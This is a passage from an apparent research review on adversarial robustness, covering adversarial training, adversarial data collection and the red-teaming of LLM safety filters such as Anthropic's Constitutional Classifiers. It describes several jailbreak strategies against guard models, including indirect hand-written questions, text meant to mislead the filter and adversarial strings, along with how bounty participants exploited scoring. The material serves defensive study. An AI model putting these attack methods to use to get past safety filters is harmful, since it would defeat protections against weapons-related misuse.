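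Other settings had smaller or more mixed effects. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than four points. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of its answers, added between half a point and one point. The gain from combining settings did not equal the sum of their separate gains.

### More images and better generators

Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers generated more with diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise step by step. Rebuffi and colleagues combined generated images with augmentation and weight averaging, which averages a network's parameters over the course of training. They reached 64.2% without outside images, more than most earlier models that used them.

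Wang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model and kept almost the same training procedure. People cannot tell the two models' images apart, but the newer model's images match real photographs more closely by a standard statistical measure. The results below separate the effects of some of the changes.

| Network | Generated images | Passes through the data | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
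| Smaller | 1 million, older generator | 800 | 60.7% |
| Smaller | 1 million, newer generator | 800 | 64.0% |
| Smaller | 20 million, newer generator | 2,400 | 67.3% |
| Larger | 50 million, newer generator | 2,000 | 70.7% |

Switching generators alone added about three points. Some of this gain may come from better labels, because Wang and colleagues specified the class of each image when using the newer generator, while the older generator's images had to be labelled afterwards. More images and longer training added another three points, and the larger network and still more images added a further three.

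These images can be made without searching for errors, and the attacks come later, when the classifier trains on the images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes another use for the generators, in which the classifier learns to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. The paper reports consistent improvements in adversarial training across several datasets and settings.

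### Scale and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the results, including one of this form:

loss = *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ + *L*₀

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other values are fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *L*₀ remains. Better generated images lower *L*₀, though not to zero.

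The formulas suggested that the best 2023 model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computing budget, scored about a point higher, at 71.6%. With a larger budget, the researchers then reached 73.7%.

They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used. This is a very long extrapolation, and it assumes no improvement in methods.

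The benchmark may account for much of the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some clearly showed a different one. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that even a strict limit on pixel changes does not guarantee that an image's label stays correct.

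### How much of the gain was ordinary practice?

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose 25 points, from 48.7% to 73.7%. Weight decay accounts for about 3.5 of these points, having raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.2% on the same network. Another 16.6 points came from the rise from 57.1% to 73.7%, which was mainly due to generated data, augmentation, longer training and a better balance of network size and data. Roughly 20 of the 25 points therefore came from changes that would count as standard practice in any other project. The other five came from a mixture of larger networks and new algorithms. Even if TRADES contributed two points to the later rise, standard practice would still account for most of the progress.

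But these practices improved adversarial training, which already searched for errors. A network trained only in the ordinary way can have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, as the one tested by Salvatore and colleagues did. The 2017 form of adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the first 49 points, and no one has shown that tuning can replace it.

These results also make it hard to interpret a disappointing trial of adversarial training. A difference of a few points, or none, could mean that the method does not help or that the developers chose poor settings. The CIFAR-10 results make it more plausible that training mistakes explain Redwood's weak gains, as dmz suspected.

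### What remains unprotected

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images, though by less than it used to. In 2017, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The 2024 record model reached 93.7%, while the best ordinary classifiers were close to 100%. Even a few extra percentage points of error could be too many for a filter that handles millions of harmless requests.

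Accuracy under attack is also far below what a high-reliability filter needs. A model with 73.7% accuracy misclassifies about one attacked image in four, on a benchmark with only ten classes and tiny images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model from Wang and colleagues scored 42.7% under AutoAttack.

The protection may not extend to changes that were absent from training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with changes of up to 30% of the pixel range, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. It kept much of its resistance when they limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so the protection extended to one unfamiliar kind of attack. In another experiment, networks trained only against large single-step changes learned to recognise those changes and had no resistance to PGD. The spam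 classifiers were similarly weak when the attack text moved to an unfamiliar position.

Many other defences looked strong in their developers' tests but failed against adaptive attacks.

### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for adversarially robust models. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Their calculation assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The robust model then has the lower expected cost if

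*c*ₐ *p*(*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is the harm avoided on attacks, and the right side is the harm from additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to *z* < *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and for which 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust version must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to be worthwhile.

The computing required makes adversarial training even harder to justify. Raff and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. The attacks alone don't explain an increase that large. By the earlier count, seven attack steps multiply the computing by about six, and the 40 steps used for handwritten digits multiply it by about 28. Larger networks and datasets could raise the total, but developers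 can choose the size of both.

They argue more persuasively that a company can often make attacks rarer or less useful without changing the model. It can require a credit card or security key to use the service, add hand-written rules, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of decisions. An attacker may also have an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a classifier could probably alter the patient's record instead.

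In one case that Raff and colleagues discuss, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax system's face-recognition check and fraudulently obtained $77 million. The researchers would have used fingerprints or, better, registered people in person and issued each of them a cryptographic key, and a more robust face classifier would have been a poor substitute for either measure.

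They see a need for robust models in some cases. For an antivirus program that attackers could study on their own computers, they considered robust training one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend that banks, governments and companies that supply models to others plan for robustness. As ordinary security improves, they expect attacking the model to become an attacker's easiest remaining option.

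### When a single miss is catastrophic

The same formula gives a very different result when a successful attack is catastrophic. If only one input in a million is an attack, but a successful attack does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust version of a model with 95% accuracy would be worthwhile even if it lost 47 points of accuracy.

Random checks cannot easily rule out attacks this rare. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to examine about 3 million inputs without finding one.

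However, adversarial training may not be enough even when the stakes are high. The formula assumes that the robust model handles an attack as well as any other input, and real models fall far short. The best CIFAR-10 network from 2024 fails on about 26% of attacked images. If an attacker needs only one success and can try ten unrelated images, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.737¹⁰, or about 95%. A filter with similar weaknesses would delay a determined attacker but not stop him.

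The delay is useful if the operator can respond during it. A company that runs a filter on its own servers can limit attempts, close suspicious accounts and repair a weakness after the first signs of an attack. Even a filter that only doubles the attacker's work may then help the other defences succeed. If attackers have their own copy of the filter, they can search for weaknesses in private for as long as they like. Most of the measures that Raff and colleagues suggest then no longer apply, and the filter itself has to withstand the search.

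The value of a more robust filter also depends on whether the filter is the easiest point to attack. Making it more robust will prevent little harm if the same dangerous information is available elsewhere with less effort. But the argument for ordinary accuracy alone becomes weak if the filter is the main obstacle, one miss is catastrophic, and attackers can keep trying.

Adversarial training helps a filter only if the developer can produce attacks like the ones it will face. For a text filter, people usually have to write these attacks, so the developer has to choose between paying for attacks and spending the same money on more ordinary examples.

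## For the same labelling effort, is adversarially collected data better than ordinary data?

An attack written by a person usually costs more than an ordinary example, so it has to teach the classifier more to be worth the money. Researchers have tested this through adversarial data collection, in which annotators write examples that fool a current model and developers then train on them. The process usually works like this:

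1. An annotator writes an example on a web page connected to the model and gives its correct label.
2. The page shows the model's answer, and the annotator earns a point or a bonus if the model is wrong.
3. Other people check the label, and the developer discards the example if they disagree with it.
4. The developer retrains the model on the examples that remain.
5. In the next round, annotators try to fool the retrained model. Their old tricks may no longer work, so they have to find new ones.

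Some projects run a single round, and others keep collecting examples against the same unchanged model.

A model that improves after training on adversarially collected data might have improved just as much with the same number of ordinary examples. In a fair comparison, researchers randomly assign annotators to groups, give the groups the same source texts and budget, train the same model on each group's examples and use the same tests. The groups should differ only in whether they are trying to fool a model. The tests should include examples that neither group wrote, because training data tends to help most on test data of the same kind.

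### A randomised study of question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, came close to this design. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT and another ELECTRA, both pretrained language models. The third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that did. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

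The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For example, if three of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled BERT, each BERT training set included three questions about that passage. One set contained the three that had fooled the model, another contained three chosen at random from the five adversarial questions, and the last contained three chosen at random from the standard group. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and the equivalent sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600.

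The table shows how often RoBERTa, a model that no worker had tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on each BERT set.

| Test set | Standard | Adversarial, random choice | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, also collected adversarially | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
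| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| SearchQA | 24.9% | 17.0% | 15.3% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. In experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on standard data than when trained on adversarial data.

Mixing the new questions with the 23,100 questions that had trained the original models did not always prevent the harm. On SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 61.9% with the original data alone, 66.6% with standard questions added, and 58.2% when the added questions were instead 11,300 that had fooled BERT.

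Questions that fooled the model were also less useful on most tests than randomly chosen questions from the same workers. Wrong labels could be part of the reason. The web page counted the model as fooled if the model's answer differed enough from the worker's, so a worwho highlighted the wrong answer could earn a bonus when the model was right. If, for example, workers marked the wrong answer on 3% of questions, all of these counted as successes, and the model really failed on 20% of the rest, about 13% of the successes would be labelling errors. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so many such errors could have remained.

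Trying to fool a model also changed what people asked about. Among 1,130 held-out questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the standard set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained on questions collected this way gets less practice at finding dates, which is an ordinary part of the task.

Comparing sets of equal size also favoured the questions that fooled the model. Only about 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 questions aimed at BERT fooled it, so the standard group wrote more than three usable questions for each one that did. At equal labelling effort, standard data would probably have done even better.

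### Twenty rounds of language inference

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that adversarial collection helps only after many rounds. They studied language inference, where a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a new sentence definitely follows from it. To make many rounds practical, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as sound and yellow fever.

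Workers wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds under each of three conditions: with no model, against a model that never changed, and against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other workers labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote a separate test set of 1,000 varied and difficult sentences about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. People labelled these sentences correctly 93.2% of the time.

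Standard data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but that model's accuracy soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model condition scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model scored about 79%. The updated-model condition also yielded fewer training examples (6,911, compared with 7,684) because checkers rejected more of the adversarial sentences.

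An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial data better value in the long run, because buying more standard examples hardly helped once accuracy had levelled off.

The adversarial data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, but by less. ALBERT scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data from the unchanged-model condition and 85.8% with data from the updated-model condition.

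The updated-model sentences were longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the paragraph. A model that saw only the new sentence could guess the label 75.4% of the time in the standard data but 69.7% in the updated-model data. A model therefore gained less from learning to predict labels from the sentence alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

Early adversarial data covers only the few tricks that beat the first model, and it has fewer of the ordinary examples that a model still needs. Later rounds add new tricks and broaden the coverage, while writers of standard data keep repeating common patterns. Suppose a difficult construction appears in one of every 1,000 sentences people write unprompted. A standard set of 7,000 sentences would contain about seven examples. If easier tricks stop working and 5% of the roughly 350 sentences accepted in one adversarial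 round use the construction, that round would contain 17 or 18 examples.

The number of rounds can't fully explain the disagreement, though. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, data collected against an unchanged model also eventually beat standard data, and that condition closely resembles Kaushik and colleagues' design. The studies also differed in how thoroughly they checked labels. Wallace and colleagues had every sentence checked, so a worker's mistake was much less likely to enter the training data as a successful attack.

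The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues tested on new sentences about paragraphs that each had hundreds of training examples, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on other datasets. Wallace and colleagues also tried two outside datasets, including HANS, which is designed to expose superficial shortcuts. All three conditions gave similar results on these datasets, and none clearly improved on the starting model. Repeated adversarial collection therefore seems to improve coverage of the material annotators work on, but neither study shows that it generally helps elsewhere.

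### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) studied a task much closer to safety filtering. Their baseline was a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round of 1,000 messages, and messages in later rounds had to fool both the baseline and the newest version.

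For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to fool. The researchers added nine safe messages for every offensive one to both datasets. The table gives each classifier's F1 score on offensive messages after all three rounds.

| Test set | Baseline | + standard data | + adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
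| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The baseline scored zero on the adversarial sets because they contain only messages it missed. Nobody chose those messages to fool the classifier trained on standard data, so its low scores reflect a real weakness. Profanity, which is easy to recognise, appeared in 18.2% of standard messages but only 1–3% of adversarial ones. Adversarial messages more often relied on negation, figurative language or world knowledge.

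The classifier trained on adversarial data had an advantage because its training data included other messages from the same rounds. But a version trained on only the first 1,000 adversarial messages scored 32.1 on the third round, more than twice the score of the classifier trained on all 3,000 standard messages. So some of what it learned carried over to later attacks.

Part of the difference may come from the threshold each classifier used for labelling text offensive. On the Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained with adversarial data caught 86% of offensive comments, compared with 82% for the one trained with standard data, but its precision was 71% instead of 82%. By these figures, it wrongly flagged nearly twice as many harmless comments. Dinan and colleagues did not match the false positive rates, so the table overstates or understates the benefit by an unknown amount. A different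 threshold alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 59.9 to 13.7.

Workers found the filter harder to fool with each round. They could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point, and their average fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. But nobody attacked the classifier trained on standard data, so we can't tell from this decline how much more protection the adversarial data gave than 3,000 ordinary messages would have.

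The workers did better again when they were shown part of a conversation and asked to continue it offensively, averaging 2.89 points against the classifier from the third round. They could now write replies that were harmless alone but offensive in context. The researchers collected another 3,000 of these messages for training. With the new data, the best classifier scored 66.4 if it could read the earlier conversation and 59.0 if it saw only the last message. The attacks revealed the problem, but part of the fix was letting the classifier read the earlier conversation, which is an ordinary improvement.

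### Retraining after an attack succeeds

A developer can also wait for real attacks and respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six known strategies for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checked each prompt before one of three language models answered it. The response had four steps:

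1. Observe one or more successful prompts from each strategy.
2. Have another language model write 1,000 variants per strategy, each applying the observed method to a different harmful request.
3. Train the guard model on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Adjust its threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

Using one observed example of each attack strategy, the response cut the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, which were absent from the guard's training data, by 93.6%. The modified versions used the same underlying strategies, so the result does not show how well the guard would handle an unrelated attack.

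Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the observed prompts, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and modified versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Generating variants is data augmentation and needs no further search for failures, but someone has to find the original attack first.

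Some variants were not real attacks. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote a question about making an emergency warning device from household items. Training the guard with such prompts labelled as attacks could teach it to block legitimate questions. After retraining, the guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts, but the researchers think the increase was small partly because the guard had trained on harmless prompts from the same source as the test.

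Even after a 93.6% reduction, a persistent attacker has good odds. If a strategy originally worked half the time, thirty independent attempts with modified versions would have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly where each failure does little harm and the developer has time to repair the weakness. They warn against relying on it alone when one harmful answer could cause substantial damage. The method also assumes the developer can detect successful jailbreaks after they happen.

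### Automated attacks and synthetic data

Language models can now write both ordinary training examples and attacks, which makes adversarial data much cheaper. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) examines data augmentation, data cleaning and automated adversarial training separately for a small guard model. Augmentation, such as paraphrasing prompts or changing their tense, had little effect on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages, so the paper turned to cleaning and adversarial training to improve results there. This study is closer to a controlled test than a comparison of finished products would be, though it combines ordinary and adversarial remedies.

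*DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard model that trains continuously on the output of an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. But the guards also differ in base model and training set size, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the attacks contributed. Recall is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a similar detection rate, 93.9%, for a system that adapts by adding to a knowledge base and learning from feedback.

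Other projects focus on ordinary synthetic data. For *SingGuard-NSFA*, 74 language models wrote pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless, much like the pairs OpenAI built from templates. *Fence* (2026) argues that synthetic data should match the distribution of inputs a guard will receive in deployment, and treats this as a complement to automated red-teaming.

Many developers combine adversarial and ordinary data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox that was trained on more than 384,000 examples, some generated by a language model told to act as a security tester. Anthropic also used both synthetic data and automated red-teaming for its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

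In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B was the best guard model on published attacks but did much worse on new ones. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, and WildGuard-7B's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. The new prompts may have been harder, but the small sample can't explain drops this large. An automated attacker that mostly reproduces known methods could therefore raise benchmark scores without adding much protection.

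### When each kind pays

Ordinary data is the better choice to start with while a classifier still misses undisguised unsafe requests. In a small test for *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), LlamaGuard-8B blocked only 72 of 100 such requests, and did substantially worse when the researchers disguised them. A developer could find the 28 undisguised requests it missed without collecting adversarial data. The results of Wallace and colleagues also support starting with ordinary data and adding adversarial data once accuracy levels off.

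The relative effort of collecting adversarial and ordinary data depends on how rare the harm is. Annotators in the human studies wrote both kinds of example, but a filter's operator already has ordinary text and only needs to label it. Suppose a label takes half a minute and a successful attack takes 13 minutes, as it did at first with Redwood's rewriting tool. If 1% of traffic is harmful, random labelling takes about 50 minutes to find one harmful example, so the attack is faster. If active learning raises the harmful share of the labelled sample to 40%, as it did for OpenAI, finding one takes just over a minute. For a harm that almost never appears in traffic, writing examples may be the only practical choice, whether or not they are meant to fool a model.

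Adversarial data also needs more careful labelling. An annotator who is paid to find mistakes tends to find ambiguous cases, as Redwood's contractors did. Checkers discarded 37% of the sentences that Wallace and colleagues collected using an updated model, compared with 30% of the standard ones. A developer who can't have each example checked several times may do better with ordinary data.

If a classifier still fails on held-out attacks of a kind it was trained on, as Redwood's did, switching to a larger model is probably a better use of resources than collecting more attacks of that kind.

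Even when adversarial examples are worth collecting, the training data should still include ordinary ones. They show the classifier what most users write and limit false alarms on harmless requests. Adversarial examples are most valuable when people will try to get past the classifier, and when annotators attack its current version under the conditions those people will face. For example, a classifier that filters conversations needs attacks spread over several messages, which annotators will not find if they can send only one.

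## How have filters for language models held up against paid red-teamers?

A developer can test how well a filter resists determined attackers by paying people to attack it. Anthropic has done this several times with filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering rewards of up to $35,000. Its researchers also described how they built and changed the filters, so one can examine how much of the protection came from standard practice. An earlier study tried a problem that should have been easier because it had only one forbidden topic.

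### One forbidden topic

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, wanted to stop language models from helping anyone build a bomb while leaving their other abilities intact. They counted an answer as a failure of the defence only if it was accurate, went well beyond an encyclopaedia summary, added information the user had not supplied, and was detailed enough for a schoolchild to follow. They judged the answers themselves because a developer could use an automatic judge as the filter and get a perfect score.

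The attackers could read the instructions given to the model and the filter, and could query both for their scores, but had no access to their internal parameters. There were five types of attack:

- 321 published jailbreaks
- a program that kept rewriting a request until it worked
- an indirect question that the researchers wrote by hand
- text in the model's answer that was meant to mislead the filter
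- a program that searched for a meaningless string to add

Five of the seven commercial models resisted every published jailbreak, but all seven failed on the hand-written question in 20–100% of attempts, with ten attempts per model. The researchers then trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 published attacks. All three resisted the published jailbreaks and the rewriting program, whose attacks resembled the training data. But they still failed on the hand-written question in 10–60% of attempts, and two of them failed against meaningless strings.

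Wang and colleagues tested separate classifiers by lowering the threshold until the classifier caught every successful attack of one type, then measuring how many harmless requests it blocked. They considered a defence broken if it blocked more than 5% of harmless requests.

| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Rewriting program | Hand-written question | Misleading text | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
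| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | not tested |
| New transcript classifier | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o handled the hand-written question far better than the smaller models, without training for this task. The researchers attributed this to its greater ability, which supports the competence view. But it failed completely against misleading text, and they concluded that greater ability had also created a new weakness.

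Their own classifier, in the last row, used GPT-4o to read the request and the answer together and work through a checklist. A simple program then blocked the exchange if any item raised a concern or if the classifier's reply was not in the expected format. Visitors to a public web page made more than 3,000 attempts to get past it and found six workable attacks, which the researchers used to improve the classifier's instructions.

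One of the 321 published jailbreaks still beat this classifier every time. A classifier that reasons to a yes-or-no answer has no threshold to lower, as commenters on Redwood's injury filter had also recognised. The only way to stop this attack by adjusting the classifier was to block everything, which is why the table shows 100%. The comparison on rewritten attacks also favours the new classifier, because the researchers searched for attacks that fooled the older classifiers but not the new one. They then aimed thousands of rewritten attacks at the new classifier itself, checked the most suspicious answers by hand, and found no failures.

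The fine-tuned classifiers caught all the published jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning theirs as well.

### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that Anthropic fine-tuned from its own language models. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what to block and allow. The table shows whether each part of the method depends on a search for failures.

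| Part | What the researchers did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Listed harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry | Ordinary |
| Synthetic data | Had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each topic, then removed accidental refusals | Ordinary |
| Augmentation | Translated and paraphrased the examples, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks | Mixed |
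| Automated red-teaming | Had a language model invent new attacks, and kept the successful ones | Adversarial |
| Harmless pool | Added a fixed set of harmless requests and answers from contractors | Ordinary |
| Training | Fine-tuned the two classifiers on the resulting data | Ordinary |
| Thresholds | Chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false positives | Mixed |

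Augmentation and threshold setting both combine standard practice with adversarial methods. The augmentation included known jailbreak styles, and the researchers needed a collection of attacks to set the threshold.

The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete, because users see each word as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss is

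loss = λ*L*ₜₑₓₜ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from what it has already learned, and λ sets the weight of this term.

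A single high estimate stops an answer, and later low estimates can't undo this. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The filter wrongly stops the answer at the second token. With these estimates, the second part of the loss is about 1.8. Replacing each estimate with the highest so far gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which raises that part of the loss to about 3.7. This version penalises the mistake more heavily and matches how the filter works in practice.

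However, training on the highest estimate so far corrects the model only at its highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore start with the plain estimates and gradually shift to the highest estimate so far over the first three-quarters of training. In tests on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the filters blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases (1.17%), the output classifier stopped the answer only after the model had given harmful information.

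### What the attack data added

The appendix on the earlier of Anthropic's two systems says that the automated red-team data improved the classifiers, but it gives no figure, and none of the appendices measures the data's effect separately. The researchers left the data out of the later system because, in early experiments, the supposedly harmless requests added to balance the attacks were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisier.

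Even when the researchers used this material, it generally made up less than 2% of the training examples, including the harmless requests. Its quality also mattered. Many automated attacks got the model to respond without answering the original harmful question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. Training on every attack that passed the basic test for success made them block too many harmless requests. So the researchers began keeping only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unprotected model would have written. They offer this as practical advice and acknowledge that they did not test all such lessons in controlled experiments.

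*Constitutional Classifiers* provides better evidence for standard machine learning practice. The researchers trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Larger input classifiers also lost less performance when the attacks used unfamiliar techniques. More training data helped substantially, and a wider range of augmentations, some of which imitate known attacks, generally helped too.

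Including synthetic examples based on the rules describing harmless requests improved the filter's robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers trained on the contractors' harmless examples either way. Without the synthetic examples, legitimate chemistry questions are more likely to get high scores, so the operator has to set a threshold that lets more attacks through. A developer can therefore make a filter harder to break by adding harmless examples to its training data, without searching for attacks.

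Classifiers built on a model straight from pretraining did better than those built on a model already trained to be helpful and harmless. The researchers suspect that the earlier safety training had taught the model an idea of harm that conflicted with their rules.

### The prototype and the later system

The paper covers two systems. Red-teamers attacked the first, a prototype that blocked far too much for ordinary use. The later system blocked very little ordinary traffic, but the paper tests it mainly with generated attacks.

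| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Automated red-team data | Included | Left out |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |
| Main test | An estimated 4,720 hours of human attacks | 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts |
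| Main result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 per report for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained them for more than six. When the researchers instead required a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's, no red-teamer got answers to more than six questions, even with all their reports combined.

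The researchers used these results to estimate how much the filters would hinder an amateur attempting a 50-step process. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with detailed answers and 50% with half the detail. With the best red-teamer's results, the average chance per step would be 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps would fall from about 8% with an unprotected model to about 2 in a million. The paper presents this estimate only as an illustration. The calculation treats every step as independent, whereas a real user could notice a mistake and ask again.

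Many of the best reports exploited the scoring. Some red-teamers reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others asked for answers so long that they were likely to include some of the expected details. The researchers thought many of these answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. This is mostly good news about the filters, but it also means the score was an imperfect measure of harm.

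The researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to compare the layers of protection. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The filters therefore reduced the success rate much more than safety training did, at least for the heavily restrictive prototype.

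The later system was much more practical. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required. But the filters wrongly blocked 26% of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes seem to come from the classifiers' limited ability.

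Of the 10,000 generated attempts, 5,681 used techniques absent from the training augmentations, so the fall to 4.4% is more convincing than it would be if all the attacks were familiar. But the generated attacks did not come from people studying this filter and learning from its refusals.

### One week in public

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by filters for chemical weapons. Its web page on *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last one.

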